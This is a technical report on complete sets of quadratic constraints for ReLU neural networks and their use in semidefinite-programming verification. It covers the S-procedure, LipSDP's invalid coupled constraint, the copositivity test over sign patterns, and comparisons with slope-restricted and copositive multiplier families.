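# Complete sets of quadratic constraints for neural-network activation functions, and why completeness matters for verification

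## How quadratic constraints turn a network into a provable inequality

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network has some property for every input in a stated range. One family of methods replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with quadratic inequalities, which a convex optimization solver combines into a proof. The choice of inequalities limits what the solver can prove. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies all the available inequalities for ReLU networks, a very common kind.

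That common kind is the ReLU network. Each layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The entries of the result, v = Wx + b, are the inputs to the layer's neurons. An activation function, which is a fixed nonlinear function, turns v into the output vector w, which becomes the next layer's x. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function φ(v) = max(0, v), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The repeated ReLU, Φ, applies φ to every entry of a vector. The rest of the network is matrix arithmetic, so the difficulty lies in the pairs (v, w) with w = Φ(v). Each neuron can be off or on, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear formula.

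### What there is to prove, and why testing falls short

A common goal is to bound the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which any two outputs differ by at most L times the difference between their inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) treats it as the basic measure of a network's sensitivity to disturbed inputs. If the constant is small, an attacker who changes the input slightly cannot change the output much. A related quantity is the gain, the largest ratio of output size to input size.

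To verify safety over a chosen set of inputs, an engineer specifies a region of acceptable outputs and seeks a proof that the network maps every input in the set into that region. For an image classifier, the set might hold every picture whose pixels differ by at most ε from those of a given photograph, and the acceptable outputs are those that leave the label unchanged.

Stability concerns a network inside a feedback loop, such as one that steers a machine and receives the machine's sensor readings. The loop is stable if its state settles to rest from any starting point once outside disturbances stop. A proof has to cover infinitely many starting points and unlimited time.

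All of these are statements about infinitely many cases, so sampling can refute them but not prove them. Vahedi Noori and colleagues drew ten million random pairs of inputs to a three-neuron network, and the largest ratio of output difference to input difference was 1.1817. This is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, since an unsampled pair might give a larger ratio. They knew the sample had come close to the worst case only because they had also proved an upper bound, which agreed to four decimals.

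A deliberate search for bad inputs is stronger than random sampling, but it can also miss them. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while behaving well almost everywhere else. They kept only the planted failures that strong adversarial attacks did not find, so anyone who tested the networks only with such attacks would have passed them.

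### Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure

A quadratic form is a polynomial whose terms all have degree two, such as 3x² − 4xy. Any quadratic form in a vector z equals zᵀMz for some symmetric matrix M. The matrix M is positive semidefinite if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z, which happens exactly when the form is a sum of squares of linear expressions. A semidefinite program minimizes a linear function of some unknowns while requiring matrices that depend linearly on those unknowns to be positive semidefinite. Semidefinite programs are convex, and solvers handle them reliably as long as the matrices are not too large.

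A quadratic constraint on an activation function is an inequality of the form

(v, w)ᵀ M (v, w) ≥ 0,

required for every v, with w the activation's output. The symmetric matrix M is the multiplier, and M is valid if the activation function does satisfy the inequality for every input. For one neuron, the multiplier with rows (0, 1) and (1, −2) gives 2w(v − w) ≥ 0. This one is valid for ReLU because the output is either 0 or v, so that w(v − w) = 0 always, a fact that goes by the name of complementarity. The inequality does lose information: the pair v = 2, w = 1 satisfies it too, although no ReLU neuron turns 2 into 1. What the engineer gets in exchange is a description in matrices, the language of semidefinite programs. Control theorists had been describing awkward components of machines this way since the 1960s, as *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted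 Activations* (2024) recounts.

The step from constraints to a proof is the S-procedure. Suppose the property to be proved is that some quadratic expression p is never negative, and that q₁, q₂ and so on are expressions already known to be nonnegative for the activation function. If one can find weights λ₁, λ₂, … ≥ 0 such that

p = (a sum of squares) + λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …,

then every term on the right is nonnegative, and so is p. Anyone can check the finished identity by multiplying it out, whatever produced the weights.

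One neuron is enough to show the whole mechanism. The claim is that a ReLU output is never larger in size than its input, or v² − w² ≥ 0. The identity

v² − w² = (v − w)² + 2w(v − w)

proves it, since the first term on the right is a square and the second is the valid constraint with weight 1.

A solver would find that weight by minimizing the gain bound L subject to L²v² − w² − 2λw(v − w) being a sum of squares. The matrix of this quadratic form has rows (L², −λ) and (−λ, 2λ − 1), and it is positive semidefinite when λ > 1/2 and L² ≥ λ²/(2λ − 1). The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 1. So the best provable bound is L = 1, which is also the true gain.

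Derinkuyu and Pınar (2006) trace the S-procedure to Lure and Postnikov, who used it in 1944 without a theoretical justification. The later justification is known as the S-lemma, which Pólik and Terlaky (2007) review at length in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*. The lemma gives a converse for a single constraint q. If q ≥ 0 implies p ≥ 0, and q is strictly positive somewhere, then a suitable weight exists. Lecture notes from Princeton University show why q must be strictly positive somewhere. The inequality −x² ≥ 0 holds only at x = 0, where −x² + x ≥ 0 also holds, but no weight λ ≥ 0 makes −x² + x ≥ −λx² true for all x, because the linear term dominates near zero. With several constraints, the converse can fail even without such degenerate cases, so a solver's failure to find weights does not show that the property is false.

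*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) brought this scheme to neural networks to prove safety over a set of inputs. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) used it to bound Lipschitz constants, with a method named LipSDP.

The proof for a whole network uses one long vector z containing the network's input, the outputs of all its neurons and the constant 1, which accommodates the biases. It combines three quadratic forms in z. The first is nonnegative whenever the input lies in the chosen set, the second is nonnegative whenever the neurons obey their activation function, and the third is at most zero exactly when the output is safe. The first two contain multipliers that a solver can choose. If some choice makes the sum of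 the three forms at most zero for every z, then the network is safe for every allowed input, because the first two forms are nonnegative for any z the real network produces from such an input, so the third must be at most zero. Stability proofs follow the same pattern, but the inequality to be proved is that an energy-like function of the state shrinks at every step.

### Invalid constraints and missing constraints

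The solver has no means of checking the inequalities it receives, so one invalid constraint can ruin everything. This happened to LipSDP. Its most accurate version included constraints that coupled pairs of neurons, and Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that these are false in general. Write Δv₁ and Δv₂ for the changes in two neurons' inputs between one network input and another, and Δw₁ and Δw₂ for the changes in their outputs. The supposed constraint was

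(Δw₁ − Δw₂) · [(Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)] ≥ 0.

Take the neuron inputs (0, 1) and (−1.5, 0). The ReLU outputs are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δw = (0, 1), and the left side is −1 · 1.5 = −1.5. (In the paper's scaling, which doubles the expression, the value should be −3; the paper prints −2. The sign is what matters.)

Pauli and colleagues built a two-neuron tanh network that follows the cosine curve between −π/2 and π/2 to within 0.0843, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both neurons receive −x plus a bias, so Δv₁ = Δv₂ for any two inputs, and the false constraint reduces to −(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0, which forces Δw₁ = Δw₂. The network's output is w₂ − w₁ plus a constant, so under the false constraint it could never change, and the method would "prove" a Lipschitz bound arbitrarily close to zero. The repair drops the coupling and gives each neuron only its own constraint. Later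 work, such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), states LipSDP in the repaired form.

A verification method is sound if every proof it produces is correct. A programming error can make a method unsound, just as a wrong lemma can, and Zhou and colleagues used planted failures to find bugs in three leading verification programs. The field's annual competition therefore penalizes wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

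If a constraint is missing, every proof is still correct, but some true properties can no longer be proved. Consider the small network f(v₁, v₂) = w₁ − w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the ReLU outputs for v₁ and v₂. Its gain is 1. Suppose the solver receives only the complementarity constraint for each neuron, w₁(v₁ − w₁) = 0 and w₂(v₂ − w₂) = 0. These equations also admit the point v = (1, −1), w = (1, −1), which ReLUs cannot produce because w₂ is negative. The output there is 2 and the input has length √2, so their ratio is √2, and no gain bound below √2 can be proved from these two equations alone.

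What the solver lacks is the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. A quadratic constraint in (v, w) has no linear terms, so this fact can enter only through products, and the product w₁w₂ ≥ 0 is enough:

v₁² + v₂² − (w₁ − w₂)² = (v₁ − w₁)² + (v₂ − w₂)² + 2w₁(v₁ − w₁) + 2w₂(v₂ − w₂) + 2w₁w₂.

Every term on the right is a square or a valid constraint, so the gain is at most 1, and the input (1, 0) attains it. The Lipschitz constant of the same network, however, is √2, attained between (2, 2) and (3, 1), where the input moves by √2 and the output by 2. The missing constraint related two neurons to each other, as is typical. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a description can be exact for each ReLU neuron separately and still give loose results for the network, because it leaves out the relations among neurons.

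### Complete sets and complete verifiers

For some years, researchers collected more such constraints without knowing whether they had found them all. A complete set for a given activation function contains all valid multipliers, so any constraint outside it is false for some input. This definition alone does not show how to check whether a multiplier M is valid. Vahedi Noori and colleagues, who credit the control theorist Carsten Scherer with raising the question of completeness, provide an explicit test for membership. It requires certain matrices computed from M to be copositive, meaning that their quadratic forms are nonnegative for every vector without negative entries.

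The word "complete" also has an older meaning in this field, which applies to verifiers. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes complete verifiers as algorithms that, given enough time, "either prove the property or produce a genuine counterexample", whereas incomplete ones may return "unknown" for a true property. *FAME* (2026) similarly defines completeness as the ability to certify any property that holds.

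Complete verifiers usually use branch and bound. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the algorithm first computes quick, crude bounds on the network's output. If these don't settle whether the property holds, it splits the problem by dividing the input set or by fixing one undecided neuron as on or off, then bounds each piece again. The property holds if every piece passes and fails if any piece yields a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines this kind of search with linear bounds that run fast on graphics processors.

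Completeness of a set concerns which inequalities are available, whereas completeness of a verifier concerns the verdict, so either can occur without the other. Branch and bound reaches a verdict with much cruder bounds than a complete set would allow, because it keeps splitting the problem until those bounds suffice. Its running time can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A semidefinite program based on the complete set does no such splitting, and when it fails it produces no counterexample. It may also fail on a true property, because testing a matrix for copositivity is computationally hard and practical solvers use a smaller set that they can search. The two approaches can in principle be combined. Complete verifiers often run a fast incomplete method inside each branch to discard it early, and a tighter set of inequalities could serve the same purpose if the computation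 were fast enough.

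## Deriving the complete set for ReLU

A multiplier M is valid if (v, w)ᵀM(v, w) ≥ 0 for every input v, which means checking infinitely many inputs. When the sign of each entry of v is fixed, though, ReLU is linear, so the left side is a quadratic form in v. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore split the input space by sign pattern and write one condition for each piece.

### The sign-pattern construction

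For a layer of n neurons, a diagonal matrix D records the sign pattern of the inputs. Its i-th diagonal entry is 1 if the input to neuron i is zero or positive, and −1 if it is negative. Let z be the vector of absolute values of the inputs, so no entry is negative (z ≥ 0). Multiplying z by D restores the signs, so the input vector is v = Dz. The matrix ½(I + D), where I is the identity matrix, has a diagonal entry of 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each neuron that is off, so the outputs are w = ½(I + D)z. For example, if v = (2, −5, 1), then D has the diagonal (1, −1, 1), z is (2, 5, 1), and w is (2, 0, 1).

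The derivation then runs as follows.

1. Fix a sign pattern D.
2. Write v = Dz and w = ½(I + D)z, with z ≥ 0.
3. Substitute both into (v, w)ᵀM(v, w). Since v and w are now linear in z, the result is a quadratic form zᵀM_D z. Its matrix is M_D = SᵀMS, where S is the matrix with D stacked on top of ½(I + D).
4. Require M_D to be copositive, which means that zᵀM_D z ≥ 0 for every z ≥ 0.
5. Repeat for all 2ⁿ sign patterns.

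M has 2n rows, while each M_D has only n, because z alone determines both v and w once the pattern is known.

Copositivity is weaker than positive semidefiniteness because it ignores vectors z with negative entries. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) has the quadratic form 2z₁z₂, which is nonnegative whenever z₁ and z₂ are, but equals −2 at z = (1, −1). The matrix is therefore copositive but not positive semidefinite. Requiring every M_D to be positive semidefinite would give only true constraints, but it would exclude many other true ones because it doesn't use the fact that absolute values are nonnegative. Positive semidefinite matrices and matrices without negative entries are clearly copositive, and so is any sum of the two.

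### Theorem 1 and its proof

Vahedi Noori and colleagues give a short proof that M is valid for the repeated ReLU if and only if M_D is copositive for every sign pattern D (Theorem 1).

Suppose first that every M_D is copositive, and take any input v. Let D be the sign pattern of v and let z = Dv. The entries of z are the absolute values of the entries of v, so z ≥ 0. Since D² = I, we have v = Dz, and the ReLU output is w = ½(I + D)z. Hence (v, w)ᵀM(v, w) = zᵀM_D z, which is nonnegative because M_D is copositive and z ≥ 0. This holds for every v, so M is valid.

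Now suppose that M is valid, and take any pattern D and any z ≥ 0. Let v = Dz and w = ReLU(v). Where D has a 1, the input vᵢ = zᵢ is nonnegative, so ReLU returns zᵢ. Where D has a −1, the input vᵢ = −zᵢ is negative or zero, so ReLU returns 0. Therefore w = ½(I + D)z, and zᵀM_D z equals (v, w)ᵀM(v, w), which is nonnegative because M is valid. This holds for every z ≥ 0, so M_D is copositive.

The resulting set is complete because every step of the argument is exact. The second half of the argument also gives a counterexample for every rejected multiplier. If some M_D fails the test at a particular z, then the proposed constraint is false at the input v = Dz, which anyone can check by hand.

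A later paper, *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), summarizes the theorem as describing the complete class with 2ᴺ copositivity conditions, where N is the number of neurons.

### One neuron

With a single neuron, M has rows (a, b) and (b, c), and the quadratic form is av² + 2bvw + cw². There are two sign patterns. If the neuron is on, v = w = z and the form becomes (a + 2b + c)z². If it is off, v = −z and w = 0, and the form becomes az². A matrix with one entry is copositive when that entry is nonnegative, so M is valid exactly when

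a ≥ 0 and a + 2b + c ≥ 0.

The complementarity constraint 2w(v − w) ≥ 0 has a = 0, b = 1 and c = −2. Both a and a + 2b + c are zero, so the constraint is valid. They must be zero because ReLU always satisfies this constraint with equality. The constraint v² − w² ≥ 0 has a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1. It is also valid, since a is 1 and a + 2b + c is 0. The constraint vw − 2w² ≥ 0 has a = 0, b = ½ and c = −2, so a + 2b + c is −1. It fails at v = 1, where the left side equals −1.

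Two inequalities on three numbers are simple enough that one can list everything in the set. Expanding the right side confirms the identity

av² + 2bvw + cw² = a(v − w)² + (a + 2b + c)w² + 2(a + b)w(v − w).

The coefficients of the two squares are the quantities that the test requires to be nonnegative, and the last term is a multiple of complementarity, which is zero for ReLU. So every valid quadratic constraint on one neuron follows from complementarity and two squares, and a solver given only complementarity can prove it. Missing constraints first become a problem with two neurons.

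### Two neurons

Two neurons have four sign patterns. The table below shows three candidate constraints under each pattern. The third is the gain claim for the network w₁ − w₂, whose output is never larger in magnitude than its input.

| Neurons 1 and 2 | v | w | w₁w₂ | v₁v₂ | v₁² + v₂² − (w₁ − w₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | (z₁, z₂) | (z₁, z₂) | z₁z₂ | z₁z₂ | 2z₁z₂ |
| on, off | (z₁, −z₂) | (z₁, 0) | 0 | −z₁z₂ | z₂² |
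| off, on | (−z₁, z₂) | (0, z₂) | 0 | −z₁z₂ | z₁² |
| off, off | (−z₁, −z₂) | (0, 0) | 0 | z₁z₂ | z₁² + z₂² |

The constraint w₁w₂ ≥ 0 passes all four tests, so it belongs to the complete set. In the top row, z₁z₂ is nonnegative only because z₁ and z₂ are, so the constraint passes the copositivity test but would fail a test for positive semidefiniteness.

The constraint v₁v₂ ≥ 0 holds unless the two inputs have opposite signs. Setting z = (1, 1) in the second row gives the counterexample v = (1, −1), where v₁v₂ = −1.

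The gain claim passes in every row, so Theorem 1 proves it without a search for weights. Its expression is a sum of squares in three of the rows, but reduces to 2z₁z₂ in the row with both neurons on. No combination of squares and complementarity equations can produce 2z₁z₂ in that row, which is why the algebraic proof of the same claim needed the term 2w₁w₂.

The signs of these candidates could be read off because none of them mixes squares with a negative product. In general, a matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, r) is copositive exactly when p ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and q ≥ −√(pr). These conditions are sufficient because, for nonnegative z₁ and z₂, the form pz₁² + 2qz₁z₂ + rz₂² is at least (√p z₁ − √r z₂)², its value when q = −√(pr). The bound on q is also necessary. If p and r are positive and q < −√(pr), the form is negative at z = (√r, √p). If p or r is zero and q is negative, the form becomes negative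 when the matching entry of z is large enough and the other is fixed at a positive value.

The constraint v₁² + v₂² + 2tw₁w₂ ≥ 0 has one free parameter, t. It matters only when both neurons are on, and the matrix for that pattern has rows (1, t) and (t, 1). The constraint is valid exactly when t ≥ −1, even though the matrix is not positive semidefinite when t > 1.

### Why every sign pattern counts

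It would be convenient if one could test neurons two at a time, or skip most of the patterns. Three neurons are enough to show that pairs do not suffice. Consider

v₁² + v₂² + v₃² − 1.6(w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃) ≥ 0.

If at most two neurons are on, at most one product remains. Its coefficient of −1.6 corresponds to t = −0.8 in the previous example, where the constraint holds, so it holds for seven of the eight sign patterns here. With all three neurons on, z = (1, 1, 1) gives 3 − 4.8 = −1.8, so the constraint fails at v = (1, 1, 1).

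The same thing can happen at any sign pattern, for any number of neurons. The following argument is worked out here. Divide M into blocks, so that the quadratic form reads vᵀAv + 2vᵀBw + wᵀCw. For two neurons i and j, the entry of M_D in row i and column j depends only on the state of those two neurons:

| Neuron i | Neuron j | Entry of M_D |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | Aᵢⱼ |
| on | off | −Aᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ |
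| off | on | −Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ |
| on | on | Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ + Bⱼᵢ + Cᵢⱼ |

When i and j differ, M contains four separate numbers for the pair (Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ, Bⱼᵢ and Cᵢⱼ), which can be chosen to give the four entries in the table any values. The diagonal has two entries, Aᵢᵢ for a neuron that is off and Aᵢᵢ + 2Bᵢᵢ + Cᵢᵢ for one that is on, and these can also take any values.

None of the 2ⁿ conditions follows from the others, so dropping any one of them admits some false constraints. With at least two neurons, we can build a constraint that fails only at a chosen target pattern. Every diagonal entry is 1. Each off-diagonal entry is −t, with t > 0, when both neurons are in the states the target assigns them, and 0 otherwise. For a pattern that agrees with the target at k neurons, the form is the sum of all zᵢ² minus 2t times the sum of the products zᵢzⱼ over pairs among those k neurons. The worst case has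 those k entries equal, and the matrix is copositive exactly when t(k − 1) ≤ 1. Only the target has k = n, so a value of t slightly above 1/(n − 1) makes the constraint fail there and pass at every other pattern. For a single neuron, the two conditions are plainly independent.

That makes 1,024 conditions for ten neurons and more than a billion for thirty, on top of the difficulty of testing each one.

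The table of entries also shows which quadratic equations hold for ReLU. If a form is zero at every pair (v, w) that ReLU produces, then zᵀM_D z is zero for all z ≥ 0, so every entry of every M_D must be zero. For i ≠ j, the entries from the top of the table down give Aᵢⱼ = 0, then Bⱼᵢ = Bᵢⱼ = 0, then Cᵢⱼ = 0. On the diagonal, Aᵢᵢ = 0 and Cᵢᵢ = −2Bᵢᵢ, which leaves 2Bᵢᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ). The only quadratic equations that hold for ReLU are therefore the n complementarity equations and their linear combinations. Only inequalities give information about pairs of different neurons.

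### Which functions satisfy every constraint

A complete set contains every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies, but these constraints do not identify ReLU uniquely, because the flipped ReLU, min(v, 0), also satisfies them. The flipped ReLU replaces every positive entry of v with zero and keeps the others. It equals −Φ(−v), so each of its input-output pairs is a ReLU pair with all signs reversed. For example, ReLU maps (3, −2) to (3, 0), and the flipped ReLU maps (−3, 2) to (−3, 0). A quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w) because the two minus signs cancel in every product. Any quadratic constraint that holds for one of the two functions at every input therefore also holds for the other.

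Theorem 2 of Vahedi Noori and colleagues states that only the repeated ReLU and the flipped ReLU satisfy all constraints in the complete set. We can test this by fixing one input v and finding which outputs w satisfy every valid constraint. The argument below is again this report's own derivation.

Let q = w − v. If w = ReLU(v), no entry of w or q is negative, since the output is at least 0 and at least as large as the input. The product of any two of the 2n numbers w₁, …, wₙ, q₁, …, qₙ is therefore nonnegative, and each product is a quadratic expression in (v, w). All these inequalities belong to the complete set.

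If any w satisfies these constraints together with v, no two of the 2n numbers wᵢ and wᵢ − vᵢ can have opposite signs, so either none is negative or none is positive. By complementarity, each wᵢ is either 0 or vᵢ. If none of the numbers is negative, then wᵢ is at least 0 and at least vᵢ, and since it equals one of them, it must be max(vᵢ, 0). If none is positive, the same reasoning with the inequalities reversed gives wᵢ = min(vᵢ, 0). Each input v therefore allows exactly two outputs, one with the maximum at every neuron and one with the minimum at every neuron, which coincide when v = 0.

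So far, this agrees with Theorem 2. However, each constraint concerns a single input v, so the complete set does not connect the choice at one input with the choice at another. For example, a function could equal max(v, 0) when the vector v has length at most 1 and min(v, 0) when v is longer. It returns one of the two permitted outputs at each input, so it satisfies every constraint in the complete set, yet it is neither ReLU nor the flipped ReLU. The published proof infers that outputs are "globally nonnegative" from constraints that hold point by point. This inference is invalid for arbitrary functions, so the theorem needs an extra assumption.

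Continuity is enough if there are at least two neurons. The two permitted outputs differ whenever v ≠ 0, since max(vᵢ, 0) − min(vᵢ, 0) = |vᵢ|. A continuous function cannot jump between them, so along any path that avoids the origin it must equal ReLU throughout or the flipped ReLU throughout. In two or more dimensions, such a path joins any two nonzero inputs, so ReLU and the flipped ReLU are the only continuous functions that remain.

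For layers of at least two neurons, we can replace continuity with the assumption that the function works entry by entry, as most activation functions do, so that each output wᵢ depends only on vᵢ. If v₁ is fixed at a nonzero value, w₁ determines the choice, and the same choice must hold for every other neuron, whatever its input. If another neuron's input is held at a nonzero value, the same reasoning fixes the choice for every value of v₁. Theorem 2 is therefore correct for such layers, even if the activation function has jumps.

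A single neuron needs separate treatment because the published proof compares two different neurons. With one input, a continuous function can equal either zero or the input on each side of the origin. The four resulting functions are ReLU, the flipped ReLU, the zero function and the identity. The conditions for n = 1 confirm the last two, because the quadratic form is av² for the zero function and (a + 2b + c)v² for the identity, and both are nonnegative for every valid M.

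Adding a second neuron excludes both the identity and the zero function. At v = (1, −1), the identity gives w₁w₂ = −1, which violates w₁w₂ ≥ 0. The zero function gives q = (−1, 1), which violates q₁q₂ ≥ 0. Only a constraint between two neurons can exclude either function, because each neuron on its own satisfies every constraint that a single ReLU does.

The paper has since appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, and the same group still summarizes its result similarly. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the complete set as the tightest bound that quadratic forms can give, since the value of a quadratic form doesn't change when all signs are reversed. This description is correct for each input taken separately. No quadratic constraint valid for ReLU can exclude the flipped output, and the complete set excludes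 every other incorrect output.

The leftover function does not matter when the claim to be proved is a quadratic inequality in v and w that should hold at every input, because such a claim is true for ReLU exactly when it is true for the flipped ReLU. It can matter when the claim has linear terms. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative, but these constraints cannot imply wᵢ ≥ 0, because the flipped ReLU satisfies them all and has negative outputs. Adding the constant 1 to the vector (v, w), as one does to handle biases, makes it possible to include the linear constraints wᵢ ≥ 0 and wᵢ ≥ vᵢ. Together with complementarity, they leave max(vᵢ, 0) as the only possible output.

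## Checking known ReLU constraints against the complete set

Engineers were using several families of ReLU constraints before the complete set appeared. Theorem 1 can confirm that a family's constraints are valid, but it doesn't directly show which valid constraints the family lacks. A change of variables makes it much easier to compare each family with the complete set. It also shows that two of the older families together contain every valid multiplier, which is a stronger result than the 2024 paper states.

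### Two nonnegative numbers for each neuron

For each neuron, let pᵢ = wᵢ and qᵢ = wᵢ − vᵢ, so pᵢ is the output and qᵢ is the amount by which the output exceeds the input. If v = (2, −5, 1), then p = (2, 0, 1) and q = (0, 5, 0). In general, p holds the positive parts of the inputs and q holds the sizes of their negative parts, so v = p − q.

For ReLU, p and q have no negative entries, and pᵢqᵢ = 0 for every i by complementarity. Conversely, any p and q with these properties come from a ReLU layer with input v = p − q.

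Substituting v = p − q and w = p turns the quadratic form of a multiplier M in (v, w) into a quadratic form in (q, p). Let N be the matrix of the new form, with one row for each qᵢ and one for each pᵢ. M is valid exactly when the new form is nonnegative for all p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 with every pᵢqᵢ = 0.

Each sign pattern in Theorem 1 corresponds to a submatrix of N. Only the row and column for pᵢ matter when neuron i is on, since qᵢ is then zero, and only those for qᵢ matter when it is off. Keeping the relevant row and column for each neuron gives the n × n matrix M_D. Together, the 2ⁿ submatrices include every entry of N except the n entries that pair a qᵢ with its own pᵢ. Those entries have no effect on ReLU because they multiply pᵢqᵢ, which is zero.

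In these variables, the earlier proof that the network w₁ − w₂ has gain at most 1 is a plain expansion:

v₁² + v₂² − (w₁ − w₂)² = q₁² + q₂² + 2p₁p₂ − 2p₁q₁ − 2p₂q₂.

The last two terms vanish for ReLU and the others cannot be negative.

### Constraints that hold for every slope-restricted function

The oldest family uses very little of what is special about ReLU. It applies to any scalar function f with f(0) = 0 whose slope between any two points lies in [0, 1], which includes tanh as well as ReLU. If the same f acts on every neuron, then two neurons in a layer give two points on one graph, and the slope condition relates them:

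(w₁ − w₂) · [(v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)] ≥ 0.

This constraint resembles the false one that once invalidated LipSDP, but it contains the values at a single network input, whereas the false one contained the changes Δv and Δw between two inputs. The points (v₁, w₁) and (v₂, w₂) lie on a common graph, but the pairs of changes need not lie on one.

The family has the general form wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0, where Q is doubly hyperdominant, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and its row and column sums are all zero or positive. Control theorists count these constraints among the Zames–Falb multipliers, a larger class that can also relate values at different times.

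The proof uses the rearrangement inequality. Let u = v − w. When a neuron's input v rises, neither w nor u can fall, so if one neuron has a larger u than another, its w is at least as large. The lists u₁, …, uₙ and w₁, …, wₙ are therefore similarly ordered, and the sum of the products wᵢuᵢ is at least as large as the sum after any reordering of one list.

If all row and column sums of Q are zero, a theorem of Birkhoff lets us write Q as a sum of terms c(I − P), where c ≥ 0 and P is a permutation matrix. Each term contributes c times the difference between the matched sum and a reshuffled sum, which is nonnegative. If some row or column sums are positive, we can add an imaginary neuron with input 0 and output 0, and choose the extra row and column of Q so that all sums become zero. The new neuron's input-output pair lies on the graph because f(0) = 0, and it contributes nothing to wᵀQu, so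 the first case applies.

Willems and Brockett published rearrangement inequalities for stability analysis in 1968, and Willems developed them in a 1971 monograph, *The Analysis of Feedback Systems*. The search for a largest family also predates the work on neural networks. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites Kulkarni and Safonov's 2002 paper, *All Multipliers for Repeated Monotone Nonlinearities*, for the result that the doubly hyperdominant constraints are the largest class valid for all slope-restricted functions through the origin. The 2002 paper states the theorem for monotone functions, and a transformation of the inputs and outputs extends it to slope-restricted ones.

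Three test functions are enough to show why no larger class works for constraints of the form wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0. The check is worked out here.

| Function | Inputs | Value of wᵀQ(v − w) |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, v) | vᵢ = 1, vⱼ = −1, all others 0 | −Qᵢⱼ |
| max(0, v − 1) | vᵢ = 2, all others 1 | sum of row i |
| min(v, 1) | vⱼ = 2, all others 1 | sum of column j |

All three functions pass through the origin and have slopes between 0 and 1, so a constraint valid for the whole class must make all three values nonnegative. These are exactly the conditions that define a doubly hyperdominant matrix.

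Only the first function in the table is ReLU. The conditions on row and column sums are needed for the shifted ReLU, the saturating function min(v, 1) and similar functions, none of which appears in a ReLU network. For example, w₁(w₂ − v₂) ≥ 0 is true for ReLU because it is p₁q₂ ≥ 0, but it is false for min(v, 1) at v = (1, 2), where w = (1, 1) and the left side is −1. An engineer who uses only the doubly hyperdominant family therefore gets a proof that also covers functions the network doesn't contain, but can't use some constraints that are true for ReLU.

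Researchers have also asked which functions satisfy all the constraints for the larger class. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020) concludes that these constraints completely characterize monotonicity among memoryless, time-invariant functions. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) proves that a pair of sequences satisfies all the time-varying multipliers exactly when it is similarly ordered. Up to limits, similarly ordered pairs are the input-output pairs of monotone functions. Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper is the corresponding result for a single function, and it leaves far fewer candidate functions.

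### Constraints that use the shape of ReLU

The first step beyond slope restrictions was to let the complementarity weights take either sign. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) does this for ReLU and adds the linear facts wᵢ ≥ 0 and wᵢ ≥ vᵢ, but the only constraint it uses between neurons is the slope condition. In the new variables, that condition reads

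p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ − p₁q₁ − p₂q₂ ≥ 0,

and since complementarity removes the last two terms, what remains is p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ ≥ 0. The family has no way to use p₁q₂ ≥ 0 alone, and no p₁p₂ ≥ 0 or q₁q₂ ≥ 0.

For the network w₁ − w₂, the false pair v = w = (1, −1) kept the gain bound at √2 when the solver had only complementarity. This pair also satisfies the slope condition, because q is zero. The linear facts exclude it, but they don't help to prove a gain bound. If we multiply the pair by a large number t, the gain inequality for a bound below √2 fails by an amount proportional to t², while the linear terms grow only in proportion to t and cannot offset this. The best gain bound from this family is therefore still √2.

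*Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (Ebihara, Waki and colleagues, 2022) uses copositive matrices to bring the sign information into quadratic constraints. Copositive matrices, unlike positive semidefinite ones, let a constraint use facts such as w ≥ 0. Since q and p have no negative entries, (q, p)ᵀQ(q, p) ≥ 0 holds for every copositive matrix Q with 2n rows. The inequalities p₁p₂ ≥ 0, q₁q₂ ≥ 0 and p₁q₂ ≥ 0 are special cases.

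Ebihara and colleagues tested the idea on a recurrent network with six neurons and two adjustable weights, a and b. At a = 1.0 and b = 1.4, copositive forms in the outputs alone were enough to prove stability. The test with Zames–Falb and polytopic constraints failed there but succeeded for many more values of a and b overall. Combining all the families proved stability for more values than using only the Zames–Falb and polytopic constraints.

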